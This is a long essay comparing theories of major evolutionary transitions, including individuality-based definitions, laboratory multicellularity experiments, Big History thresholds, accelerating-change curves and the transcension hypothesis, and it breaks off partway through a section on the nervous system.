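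Language need not be the last transition in the series either. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999), in *The Origins of Life*, their version of the theory for general readers, reportedly raised the electronic storage of information as a possible further transition. The idea would appeal to them because a file of 200 bits can hold any of 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ messages, and computers copy files with very few errors. But writing and printing also changed how people store and transmit information, and neither is listed as a separate transition. Electronic storage would need to be important in some further way to qualify, and by itself it does not turn independently reproducing units into parts of a larger one. Szathmáry discussed AI directly in a 2026 paper.

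### The 2015 revision

Szathmáry's revised list has seven entries: protocells (the first simple cells), the genetic code, eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellular bodies, eusocial animal societies, and human societies with language. He merged the origin of chromosomes with that of protocells. He combined the origin of sex with that of eukaryotic cells because the two now seem to have evolved together, but he allowed that sex might become a separate entry again if a better account emerged of how those cells arose.

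Plastids, the organelles in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, are the only new entry. They descend from bacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed, much as mitochondria do, but they arrived much later, when the eukaryotic cell was already well established. Some eukaryotic cells also acquired plastids by engulfing other eukaryotic cells that already had them, which has no known parallel among mitochondria.

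The revision also divides each transition into three phases, an idea Szathmáry took from the biologist Andrew Bourke. In the formation phase, the larger unit comes into being. In the maintenance phase, something keeps conflict among its parts in check, and in the transformation phase, the unit evolves further as a whole. As multicellular bodies evolve, cells first benefit from the size they gain by sticking together, then limits on cell division appear, and later a germ line that separates early from the rest of the body. Insect colonies form, control conflict through dominance, punishment and policing, and then evolve distinct reproductive and worker castes. The scheme helps separate causes that operate at different times. For example, a germ line can't explain why cells first clumped together if it evolved long afterwards. Szathmáry admits that biologists cannot yet mark out the phases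 systematically for every transition.

Szathmáry added a category of limited transitions, which have the usual features of a major transition but did not lead to a great diversity of descendants. One is *Paulinella*, an amoeba-like organism whose ancestor engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago, independently of the similar event in the ancestor of plants. Whether a transition counts as major therefore depends partly on what happens later, and Szathmáry accepts that nobody could tell while it was under way. He does think the early signs of a transition are recognizable. Units that once reproduced independently join together, they benefit from their different functions, and something new appears in how they pass on information.

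The nervous system is still not on the list. Szathmáry groups it with the vertebrate immune system under what he calls filial transitions, in which a new Darwinian system arises inside an existing organism. He calls the origin of these transitions a major unsolved issue. This gives the nervous system a place in the theory, but it adds another kind of event to a list that critics already found too mixed.

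The evolutionary biologist David Queller described the 1995 book as two books in one, about inheritance and about cooperation. Szathmáry considers the combination a strength, since anything that evolves by natural selection must both multiply and pass on its differences, and a major change could affect either. The error threshold supports his view for early life, when more information required more cooperation. The connection is much weaker for language, which greatly increased what people could pass on, though they still reproduced as individuals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* reports that later work has sought unity by focusing on how new individuals form from old ones.

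## The narrower view: a transition makes a new individual

Several biologists and philosophers have kept only one of the two themes Queller identified, cooperation. They want to explain how things that once reproduced separately became parts of a new individual, a whole on which natural selection acts as it once acted on the parts. The idea is older than the 1995 programme. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), Leo Buss argued that the animal body arose from conflict between selection on cells and selection on the groups they formed. Richard Michod developed a mathematical theory of such conflicts in the 1990s.

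### Dependence and conflict

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a major transition. The parts must depend on each other, having lost the ability to reproduce independently, as in many of the 1995 transitions. The group must also have so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as a single organism, adapted to maximize its own reproduction.

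A group can meet either condition without the other. Members of some social aphid groups have almost no conflict of interest, but a queen can still breed without her helpers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony needs. Slime moulds meet neither condition. Their amoebae can live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when the environment is harsh, and some strains contribute less than their share to it. West and colleagues say humans also meet neither condition.

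The narrower view removes the genetic code, sex and language from the list, and Okasha would also remove the switch from RNA to DNA. He gives three reasons. First, "the way in which information is transmitted" is a murky notion, and it is unclear how changes in it relate to the origin of larger units. Second, the remaining events are objectively similar, so they are more likely to form what philosophers call a natural kind than a list of whatever an author finds important. Third, a general theory is more likely to succeed if its cases are alike. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, a 2024 review, lists four uncontroversial cases: the first protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular bodies and insect societies with sterile castes.

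### Selection between groups and within them

Suppose twenty cells live in two groups of ten, and half of the twenty are cooperators. Each cell leaves one copy, plus a bonus of up to five copies in proportion to the share of cooperators in its group. Helping reduces a cooperator's own total by one copy, so in any mixed group cooperators leave fewer copies than non-cooperators.

Suppose the first group has eight cooperators and the second has two. In the first group the bonus is four, so each cooperator leaves four copies and each of the others leaves five, which makes 32 cooperators among 42 cells. In the second group the bonus is one, which makes 2 cooperators among 18 cells. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 80 to 76 percent in the first and from 20 to 11 percent in the second. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to about 57 percent (34 of 60), because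 the group with more cooperators grows much faster.

If each group had grown just as much but kept its original mixture, 37.2 of the 60 cells, or 62 percent, would be cooperators. Selection between groups therefore added 12 percentage points, and selection within groups took away 5.3. The same calculation gives very different results for other ways of dividing the twenty cells into groups, although the total is always 60 copies.

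| Cooperators in the two groups | Between groups | Within groups | Cooperators' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −8.3 points | 41.7% |
| 8 and 2 | +12.0 points | −5.3 points | 56.7% |
| 10 and 0 | +33.3 points | 0 | 83.3% |

In the last row, every group grows from a single cell, as an animal's body does, so all the variation lies between groups.

Groups also have to restart from a single cell each generation. If the groups with eight and two cooperators kept growing by the same rule, the cooperators' overall share would rise to about 64 percent by the third generation and then fall towards zero. The better group would come to make up nearly the whole population, but cooperators would become rarer within it. With repeated single-cell starts, a mutant that stops cooperating may spread inside the group where it arose, but its descendants must then found their own groups.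 Those groups contain no cooperators to exploit, so each cell leaves one copy, compared with five for a cell among cooperators.

Biologists often reach the same result by calculating relatedness instead. Okasha notes that many of them regard the two methods as equivalent, though he doubts that both always identify causes equally well. West and colleagues, who prefer relatedness, find the pattern expected from the example. Bodies whose cells cannot live apart have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division. Where separate cells gather into a group, as in slime moulds, multicellular life has remained optional.

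In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith used three scales to judge how far a collective reproduces as a unit: how narrow this bottleneck between generations is, how far reproduction is confined to specialized parts, and how well integrated the whole is. On his account, a sponge or a buffalo herd can be an individual to some degree, so there is no need to decide exactly when a transition is complete.

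### Unions of relatives and unions of strangers

Cells that descend from one cell have little evolutionary reason to compete, but at first they also have little to offer one another, because they all do the same things. Queller called unions of this kind fraternal. As in the first of Szathmáry's three phases, the early advantage was probably size, such as being too large for a predator to eat. The harder problem is getting the group to reproduce as a whole. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a fraternal transition needs some mechanism of development that regulates the life cycle and makes this possible. If a clump of identical cells only grows and falls apart, it leaves no offspring groups on which selection can act.

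In an egalitarian transition, Queller's term for a union of unlike partners, the division of labour exists from the start. Certain marine flatworms, for example, have no digestive tract and live on what their bacteria make for them. But each partner reproduces in its own way, so Rainey thinks the difficulty is to align their reproductive interests and create a joint heredity, in which the same partners pass to the next generation together. Both happened in the union of the mitochondrion and its host cell.

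Whether the smaller partner helps or exploits its host depends heavily on how it spreads. If bacteria pass only from a parent host to its offspring, and those in each host are genetically identical, they can leave more descendants only by helping the host reproduce. Bacteria that can spread to unrelated hosts may do better by exploiting the present one. West and colleagues report that in a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner accompanied the loss of spread between unrelated hosts. Hosts can also give fewer resources to poor partners, as legumes do with root bacteria that supply less nitrogen, though West and colleagues doubt that this suppresses competition enough for a full transition. They acknowledge that biologists understand unions between species much less well than unions of relatives.

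### Snowflake yeast

Fraternal transitions are easier to study in a laboratory because yeast and bacteria reproduce in hours. William Ratcliff's group works with a mutant of brewer's yeast in which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, forming branching clusters shaped like snowflakes. A cluster that grows too large breaks under its own strain, and the pieces grow into new clusters whose cells are still close relatives.

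Ratcliff's group began its long-term experiment in 2018. Each day the researchers grow yeast in a liquid medium and transfer the clusters that sink fastest, which favours large ones. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes the first 600 transfers, about 3,000 generations. Clusters in populations grown without oxygen became about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see with the naked eye. They also became more than 10,000 times tougher, going from weaker than gelatin to about as strong and tough as wood. Their cells had become longer, which relieved the strain of crowding, and their branches had grown around one another, so breaking a single connection no longer released a piece.

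*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports on the yeast over 1,000 rounds of selection. Cells with four sets of chromosomes instead of two arose and spread within the first 50 days. In most laboratory populations such cells soon lose the extra chromosomes, but here they persisted because they were larger and longer and so made larger clusters. In another part of the experiment, one multicellular ancestor gave rise to two specialized lineages that still coexisted after 715 transfers. Bozdag, who started the experiment, reports on his website that it has passed 1,500 days and about 7,500 generations.

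These changes in cell shape were useful because of what they did for the cluster. But the researchers chose large clusters every day, so it is unsurprising that large clusters evolved. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz and colleagues, 2023) provides a more telling comparison, between snowflake yeast and a strain whose separate cells clump together, both put through the same daily routine of growth and settling. The clumping yeast gained nearly all of its extra fitness from faster cell growth, whereas the snowflake yeast gained mainly from traits of the group, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

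Under West and colleagues' definition, the yeast has still not completed a transition. It has no specialized cell types that depend on one another, and a cell separated from its cluster can start a new cluster.

### Bacterial mats with a life cycle

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* shows the problem of group reproduction more directly. In a tube of still broth, mutants appear that overproduce a glue. Their daughter cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Eventually the mat produces "cheats", cells that make no glue but benefit from the oxygen. As they multiply, the mat weakens and sinks.

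In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested whether the cheats could serve as a primitive germ line. Each mat grew from a single type of glue-making cell for six days, and by the end it had to be intact and have produced some cheats. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh tube, where they had to produce glue-makers again within three days. One colony of the most common glue-making type then started the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth cycle, mostly because the mats had not produced cheats in time.

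The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population, so successful lines had offspring. After ten cycles, the lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells. The evidence for the decrease in cells is stronger than the evidence for the increase in new mats. Chance alone would produce an increase at least as large about four times in a hundred.

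In the most successful line, a mutation had disabled part of the cell's system for repairing copying errors. Errors became frequent in a run of seven identical DNA letters in one gene, and adding or losing a letter there switched glue production off or on. When the researchers restored normal repair, the line switched much less reliably. A process that began as a series of lucky mutations was becoming a crude programme of development, although this switch arose in only one lineage.

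A control experiment differed only in that the researchers discarded the cheats and used glue-making cells to start both phases. Here too the lines left more mats, but the number of cells in each mat also rose, and the mats became slower to produce cheats. Better growth of individual cells could explain all of the improvement. Both treatments passed through a single type of cell each cycle and had selection among lines, so a bottleneck seems to remove conflict but not, by itself, to give selection a new group trait to act on.

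Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted the first result as "fitness decoupling", Michod's term for the point in a transition where the group's success no longer follows that of its cells. Three of them later helped correct that reading in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), where Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues point out that the experiment measured the success of lines over a whole cycle but the success of cells over only part of one. If mats keep the same average size, a line that doubles its number of mats also doubles its number of cells, so the two growth rates must match over equal periods. The bacteria had given up fast short-term growth in exchange for switching reliably later in the cycle.

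Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for moments when a group escapes such a trade-off. For example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which ruins the enzyme that some bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air, so one cell cannot do both jobs well at once. Some cyanobacteria form chains in which different cells do the two jobs. A biologist can look for that kind of change without deciding whose fitness to count.

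### Scaffolding

Selection between groups requires groups that reproduce, but group reproduction seems to be the sort of complicated trait that only selection between groups could produce. In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) mention that it is similarly hard to describe transitions at all without being circular.

In 2020, Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed that the environment can make groups of cells subject to natural selection, which they called ecological scaffolding. In a pond, for example, bacteria might form mats around the stems of reeds, which keep the mats apart. Now and then a mat dies, and a few cells from another reed drift over and start a new one. The new mat resembles the mat its founders came from, so the mats form a Darwinian population even though no bacterium has any adaptation for living in groups. In the model, cells that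 divide quickly outgrow their neighbours in the same patch, but their patch does not last as long or found as many others. Over many rounds, selection therefore favours cells that divide more slowly.

Such a group can reproduce only while the reeds are there. The transition stops depending on the pond only when the cells evolve ways of doing for themselves what their surroundings did for them. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the researchers with their tubes and pipettes were the scaffold, and the genetic switch was perhaps a first step towards replacing it. The details of the scaffold affect which traits evolve. *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* reports that when cells from different lines competed during the dispersal phase, cell growth improved but the traits that helped groups declined. Nobody yet knows how often natural surroundings keep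 groups separate enough, for long enough, to start a transition.

### Brains, culture and what a definition can test

By this criterion, evolving a brain does not make an animal a new individual. Its nerve cells arose by differentiation inside an existing organism, as Okasha says of organs generally, rather than from free-living units joining together. Language also fails the criterion because people still reproduce as individuals. The narrow view therefore leaves out most of Turchin's ladder, along with the nervous system that Jablonka and Lamb wanted to add. This is a strange result for anyone who wants a theory of the largest changes in the history of life.

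West and colleagues would answer that importance is a separate question from theirs, which is when individuality moves to a higher level. That does not depend on how complex the result is or how much it changes the planet. Szathmáry defends the broader scheme partly by arguing that a new individual often needs a new kind of inheritance before it can develop fully. He may well be right, but that makes inheritance one of the causes of a transition, which biologists can study without including it in the definition.

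Others have used the individuality criterion itself to bring culture back in. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that human groups, like multicellular bodies, have division of labour, communication and members who depend on one another's success. They also argue that early humans developed egalitarian societies in which competition was low and culture accumulated quickly. The resemblances are real but fall well short of mutual dependence in West and colleagues' sense. The biologist Stephen Stearns has suggested that humans may have "stalled" partway through a transition. Okasha warns that a halfway degree of cooperation may instead be stable, with no transition under way. West and colleagues leave open how cultural evolution would affect their analysis.

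The best argument for the narrow definition is that it supports claims that could turn out to be false. One such claim is that plant and animal bodies whose cells can no longer reproduce apart must form from clonal groups. Finding a species in which unrelated cells regularly gathered to form such a body would refute it. It is much harder to say what observation would show that writing or the nervous system did not change the transmission of information enough to count as a major transition.

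Applying the definition takes judgment, because no organism is free of conflict. In some plants, genes outside the cell nucleus, which pass to the next generation only through seeds, stop the plant from producing pollen. West and colleagues still count the plant as an individual, because they consider the conflict small enough to ignore for most of its traits.

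## The cosmic view: Big History thresholds, accelerating change and the transcension hypothesis

Stars do not pass on heritable differences, so the formation of the first star cannot have been a transition in individuality. Some writers nevertheless place stars, cells and civilizations in a single series of steps. They need a criterion that also applies to things that do not reproduce, and they have tried complexity, energy use, the pace of change and physical density.

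### Christian's thresholds

Big History is a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one history. In his lecture course *Big History* (2008), the historian David Christian divided that history into eight "thresholds of increasing complexity":

1. The Big Bang
2. The first stars
3. New chemical elements
4. The Earth and the solar system
5. Life
6. Human beings
7. Agriculture
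8. The "Modern Revolution", which produced industrial society

P2P Foundation's *Complexity Thresholds and Complexity Transitions* traces the scheme to Christian's March 2011 TED talk, but he had used it in his course three years earlier.

According to OER Project's *An Introduction to Big History*, part of a history course for schools, a threshold occurs when specific ingredients come together under the right "Goldilocks conditions" and create something new and more complex. For the first stars, the ingredients were hydrogen and helium. The conditions were slight differences in density, which let gravity pull the denser regions together until they became hot enough for nuclear fusion. A star is more complex than the thin, nearly uniform gas it came from because it has a hot core and cooler outer layers.

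A cake also fits the definition, since it needs specific ingredients and the right temperature and is more intricate than flour and eggs. It is not on the list of thresholds because it is not important enough, but the definition gives no way to measure importance. This matters little for teaching. Christian wanted to fit 13.8 billion years into one course, and OER Project also presents an alternative by the geologist Walter Alvarez, who divided the same history into four movements. The gap matters more for anyone using the thresholds to predict the next one.

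Christian's list hardly overlaps with the biologists' lists. The complex cell, sex and the animal body, which are all on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, fall between his fifth and sixth thresholds. The definition of a threshold also doesn't require any particular change in the parts. Hydrogen nuclei lose their separate existence when they fuse in a star, but people still reproduced as individuals after agriculture and modern industry, each of which is a threshold on Christian's list.

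Big History Project's *Threshold 9 Card*, a classroom worksheet, asks students to predict the next threshold's ingredients, conditions and new complexity. In OER Project's *The Ninth Threshold*, Christian says the ingredients already exist on Earth, where one species has enough power to change the planet's evolution deliberately. He says the Goldilocks condition is that people can now pool their knowledge and work together on a planetary scale. He leaves open whether they will collaborate well enough and whether they will manage the planet for good or ill. In *Threshold 9*, Bohan proposes a story about the next hundred years that could serve as a roadmap. She lists artificial intelligence, along with climate change and declining biodiversity, among the things people must think about seriously.

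### Chaisson's measure: energy flow per unit of mass

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed measuring complexity with a number instead of relying on judgment. His history of the cosmos has seven epochs, which *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’* lists as particulate, galactic, stellar, planetary, chemical, biological and cultural. To compare things from different epochs, Chaisson divides the energy flowing through a system each second by the system's mass. He calls the result energy rate density and argues that it rises with complexity.

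| System | Ergs per second per gram (Chaisson's unit) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| A plant | 900 | 0.09 |
| An animal | 20,000 | 2 |
| Modern human society | 500,000 | 50 |

The first value follows from the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and its mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Per kilogram, an animal gives off about 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun.

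The last value depends on what counts as part of a society. Chaisson divides the energy people use by their body mass, although most of that energy goes through engines, furnaces and buildings. If the mass also included a thousand kilograms of buildings, roads and machines for every kilogram of human body mass, the value would be about 0.05 watts per kilogram, less than a plant's.

A simple system can also have a high value. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full uses 1,000 watts per kilogram, twenty times the value for civilization. Chaisson's supporters could exclude the kettle by restricting the measure to systems that build and maintain themselves. But this would also exclude any machine that people have to make and repair, and deciding whether a system maintains itself is no easier than deciding whether it is complex.

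The measure can help assess whether a society has enough energy for another step. *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’* focuses on how much energy may be available in future and how much social complexity it could support. The measure does not capture autonomy, because a free society and a dictatorship with the same population and energy use would get the same score.

### Dates that converge on a year

Other writers looked at when the steps happened. In the early 2000s Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, and Theodore Modis, in Geneva, independently compiled lists of turning points. Panov's list begins with the origin of life 4 billion years ago. The Russian version ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, and the English version with the information revolution of 1950. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reproduced a version of Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with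 27 milestones from the first stars of the Milky Way to the Internet. Kurzweil used it to support his forecast of a "Singularity", a period of extraordinarily rapid technological change, around 2045.

Neither list is based on a single criterion. Panov includes the extinction of the dinosaurs and Modis includes the first orangutan, and neither event created a new level of control or a new kind of individual. Both were looking for a pattern in which each interval between events is shorter than the one before.

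If the intervals shrink by a constant ratio, the dates approach a limit. Suppose one turning point occurs in the year 100, the next comes 1,000 years later, and each interval after that is half as long as the last. The later turning points then fall in 1100, 1600, 1850, 1975 and so on. The sum of the intervals approaches 2,000 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many turning points would have to occur before 2100. The twenty-first interval would last about eight hours. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution can't happen that quickly, so the pattern has to break down before the limit.

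*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) explains that Panov found each interval in his list to be on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. In Panov's formula, turning point number *n* falls T/2.67ⁿ years before the limit, which he calculated as 2004, and T is the length of the whole series. With T set at 4 billion years, the formula gives the dates in the middle column below.

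| Event and its number in Panov's list | Date from the formula | Panov's date |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crisis (1) | 1.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life (2) | 560 million years ago | 510–590 million years ago |
| End of the dinosaurs (4) | 79 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools (7) | 4.1 million years ago | 1.6–2.0 million years ago |
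| Farming (12) | 30,000 years ago | 9,000–12,000 years ago |
| Printing and early manufacturing (16) | 1404 | 1450–1550 |
| Information revolution (18) | 1920 | 1950 |

This is a good match over a very long period for a formula with so few numbers. Its date for farming is off by about 18,000 years, although an error of that size hardly shows on a logarithmic graph that runs from decades to billions of years.

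Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-term social change, analysed both lists in the same way. For each event, he divided one by the number of years until the next event to get a rate of change in events per year. He then searched for the limiting date at which a simple curve best fitted these rates. For the list that Kurzweil used, the rate is about 2.05 divided by the number of years remaining until 2029. For Panov's list, it is about 1.9 divided by the number of years remaining until 2027. Both curves give roughly one turning point per billion years at two billion years before the limit, and one per century at 200 years before it. Each curve accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates.

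Korotayev also corrected Kurzweil, who had described the acceleration as exponential. The curve that fits the lists is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a particular date, while exponential growth, such as compound interest, never does. But the calculated date depends on the method. From the same list, Panov calculated 2004 and Korotayev calculated 2027.

### Does the choice of events produce the curve?

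Korotayev says he had serious doubts when he first came across these calculations, and he has many complaints about which events Panov and Modis selected and how they dated them. The selection could easily affect the result. Panov counts the appearance of all the main animal groups in the Cambrian explosion as one event, yet he lists two stages of Old Stone Age toolmaking separately. An author who listed the first molluscs, the first arthropods and the first vertebrates separately would find a burst of very rapid change more than 500 million years ago instead of a smooth curve.

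Korotayev replies that Panov and Modis arrived at nearly the same curve independently. They had no source in common, and Panov worked mostly from Russian publications. Their lists differ in length, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Neither had tried to fit the equation that Korotayev used. Korotayev had not expected such similar results, and they persuaded him to take the lists seriously.

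The reply shows that neither man copied the other or adjusted his list to suit the equation. It does not show that the events follow a law, because a very loose regularity is enough to produce the close fit. In the list Kurzweil used, the time from each event to 2029 is between 1.3 and 3 times the gap before the next event. The rate of events, calculated as one divided by the gap, is therefore fairly close to two divided by the time remaining. These differences are almost invisible over a period in which the rate rises by a factor of more than a hundred million. The ratio of the time remaining to the gap can't fall below one, since the next event has to come before 2029, and it gets large only if several events crowd together long before then. An author who picks a few great landmarks from each remote era, and divides recent history more finely because people know more about it, will avoid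 such crowding without intending to.

The disagreement between the lists supports the objection as much as the reply. If two authors can choose largely different events and still get the same curve, the curve may reflect how people space out landmarks when they summarize the past. The evidence for the limiting date is weaker still, because the date depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Moving it by twenty years greatly changes the time between it and an event in 1950, but hardly affects the time since the Cambrian explosion.

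For human history, at least, some evidence of acceleration doesn't depend on anyone's list of landmarks. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that world population had followed the same type of curve since the year 1, with a limit in November 2026. Alexey Fomin later calculated that population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's human turning points and the next, while the intervals shrank by a similar factor. The two trends are plausibly connected, because more people make more inventions and better technology supports more people. Korotayev (2022) adds that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs when describing seven out of eight revolutions. This mechanism could explain why the intervals between farming, cities and industry became shorter, but it doesn't obviously apply to turning points before humans, such as those in the time of the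 dinosaurs.

Korotayev rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. World population left von Foerster's curve in the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow. The curve predicted almost 31 billion people by 2020, but there were fewer than 8 billion. Korotayev expects the overall pace of change to leave its curve in the same way. He therefore treats 2027 and 2029 as marking an inflection point, after which change slows over the long term, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. Modis likewise puts the greatest acceleration around 2000. The Big Historian Akop Nazaretyan instead expects a ninth threshold around the middle of this century, more profound than the agricultural and modern ones. The fitted curve can't settle the dispute, because it stops making sense at the point where they disagree.

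### Evolutionary development

The futurist John Smart thinks accelerating change has a destination. He bases this on what he calls evolutionary development, which combines unpredictable variation, or "evolution", with predictable convergence, or "development". Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints but the same organs in the same places. Smart argues that the universe as a whole also develops and evolves in this sense. On this view, nobody could have predicted the tiger, but eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages, were likely to appear wherever animals moved about in the light.

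Convergence of this kind does make some results of evolution more predictable than others, but comparing the universe to an embryo is a much stronger claim. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection acted on a long line of ancestors that developed in much the same way, and the universe has no known ancestors. Smart entertains the physicist Lee Smolin's idea that universes reproduce through black holes, but nobody has observed this. Biologists can also compare the many cases in which eyes evolved on Earth, whereas there is only one known case of technological civilization.

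### The transcension hypothesis and the silent sky

If intelligent life is common and some civilizations are millions of years older than ours, astronomers might expect to find signals or large structures in space. They have found none, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Smart presented an explanation at a Royal Society conference in 2010 and published it in 2012. Smart (2021) restates it in *The Goodness of the Universe*, suggesting that advanced intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated to venture into inner space".

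Smart uses "inner space" to mean smaller and denser scales. He starts with computers, which do more and more work with less space, time, energy and matter. He calls this trend STEM compression, and *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (Last, 2015) uses the idea in a theory of human societies. Smart then assumes that the trend continues and that every advanced civilization follows it, because dense, miniature systems are the best for computing. Black holes are the densest known objects, so he expects civilizations to end up in environments that resemble them. Such a civilization would have little reason to spread across the galaxy or send out signals, so the sky would be silent even if intelligence were common.

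Smart therefore counts a civilization as advancing when it becomes more efficient at a smaller and denser scale. This criterion applies to the civilization as a whole, not to what happens to its members. Two equally dense computers could meet it even if one contained billions of independent minds and the other a single mind that had absorbed them all.

Smart's hypothesis predicts that detectable signs of each civilization should reliably cease once it passes through its technological singularity. It also predicts that astronomers should find planets with signs of life much less often in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone than farther out, because older civilizations should be more common there. An equal or higher frequency in the inner region would count against the hypothesis. A lower frequency would be harder to interpret, because stars are more crowded towards the centre of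 the galaxy and exploding ones may sterilize more planets. The comparison also needs a large sample of planets with life, and astronomers have not yet confirmed life anywhere besides the Earth.

A single old civilization that still broadcast, or that had filled a region of the galaxy with visible structures, would be more damaging to the hypothesis. Smart needs nearly every civilization to make the same choice, including any that value exploration more than efficiency. He can answer that a developmental process is reliable by definition, much as nearly all healthy embryos grow a heart, but critics doubt that civilizations develop in this way. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* notes that the hypothesis draws on a transformation that people anticipate in humanity's own future. The hypothesis extends this forecast to all civilizations, although it has not yet come true for any known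 civilization.

The claim that miniaturization would make civilizations fall silent is also doubtful. Computer components have shrunk enormously since the 1960s, yet computers' total energy use has grown because people found more uses for computers as they became cheaper. A civilization with very efficient machines might still want the energy of many stars.

Other explanations of the silence do not require civilizations to go anywhere. Garrett (2025) suggests that advanced civilizations may leave traces that humans cannot detect with current technology and ways of thinking, and proposes using AI to search astronomical data for anomalies nobody has thought to look for. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, questions whether advanced minds would have technology, since an intellect with unlimited memory and processing capacity would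 not need it.

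## Control or information: the same events under each test

Big History needs a measure that also covers stars. The theories that begin with living things have far more in common, and the simplest way to compare them is to apply each theory's test to the same events. Turchin looked for a new level of control, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for a new way of passing on heritable information, and the narrower view of the major transitions requires a new individual.

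The first seven rows below mostly follow published verdicts. The last two apply the same definitions to cases that biologists seldom discuss.

| Event | New control? | New transmission of information? | New individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic code | Yes, loosely: genes determine which proteins the cell makes | Yes, as a code, though genes still pass from parent to offspring as before | Disputed: perhaps a merger of molecular networks |
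| Eukaryotic cell | Yes: the cell restricts how its mitochondria multiply | Yes: once-separate genomes pass on together | Yes |
| Sex | Doubtful: no part of a species directs the rest | Yes: offspring combine genes from two parents | No |
| Multicellular body | Yes by structure, no by function | Disputed: cells pass on which genes are active, but single cells already did | Yes |
| Ant colony | Yes | Disputed: signals and perhaps social learning, but genes still pass through eggs and sperm | Yes, where workers cannot breed |
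| Nervous system and learning | Yes, several times over | Within the body at once, between generations only later | No |
| Language | Yes: culture controls thinking | Yes | No |
| The state | Yes: laws and officials restrict what people do | Doubtful: states use records, but so do others | No |
| An AI system that directs other AI systems | Yes | Not merely by directing them | Not merely by directing them |

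Only the eukaryotic cell passes all three tests without much argument. Almost all of the nine events pass the control test, but only three clearly produced a new individual.

### Sex

When an organism clones itself, each of its genes almost always reaches the offspring. When it reproduces sexually, each gene has about an even chance of reaching a given offspring. Jablonka and Lamb conclude that sex makes the gene, rather than the organism's whole set of genes, the unit that parents pass on. Offspring can therefore inherit a helpful mutation without a harmful one that the parent also carries. Suppose a plant has one copy of a helpful mutation and one copy of a harmful mutation on a different chromosome. All its clones get both. If it mates with a plant that has neither, about a quarter of the offspring get only the helpful mutation.

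Sexual reproduction changed inheritance as much as most of the transitions on the 1995 list did, and it arose without a controller. Turchin's colleagues named the species as the new metasystem, but they seem to have had trouble placing sexual reproduction in their scheme. In *The History of Evolution*, Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) put it on a "biological" track parallel to the "cognitive" track of reflexes and thought, so the sequence of controls from movement to culture leaves it out. The formula "control of reproduction = mate choice" would fit many sexual organisms poorly, such as wind-pollinated plants, which choose very little.

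The individuality test also misses what happened. Jablonka and Lamb agree that a species is not an individual, since it is not an integrated whole that reproduces as a unit. They still consider it a new unit of evolution with a boundary, because its members exchange genes with one another and not with outsiders. That boundary can begin without a genetic difference. If birds in two valleys learn different courtship songs, the two groups may stop interbreeding, and their genes then diverge.

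Szathmáry dropped sex from the list of major transitions in 2015. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, put it back because he wanted his theory to handle as many transitions as possible. He asked what allows evolution to keep producing new things instead of stalling, and proposed five conditions: reproduction, heritable variation, differences in the number of offspring, the joining and splitting of units, and cooperation among parts. He checked these against seven biological transitions, seven from the history of human societies, and language.

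A broad sample suits that purpose, but sex is an easy case because Turney's conditions permit sexual reproduction as an option without specifying a mechanism. He was looking only for what makes a transition possible, not what makes it likely, so a theory can pass that test and still explain very little about why sex evolved.

### The nervous system and learning

Jablonka and Lamb admit that they too overlooked the nervous system in earlier work, because they were thinking about information that passes between individuals, and nerve signals pass between cells inside one body. They came to regard this as a poor reason. Nerve nets like those of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, carry messages faster and to more specific targets than hormones do. Even a few nerve cells can form very many circuits, which can store memories. Nervous systems made animals more tightly integrated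 and able to adjust their behaviour quickly.

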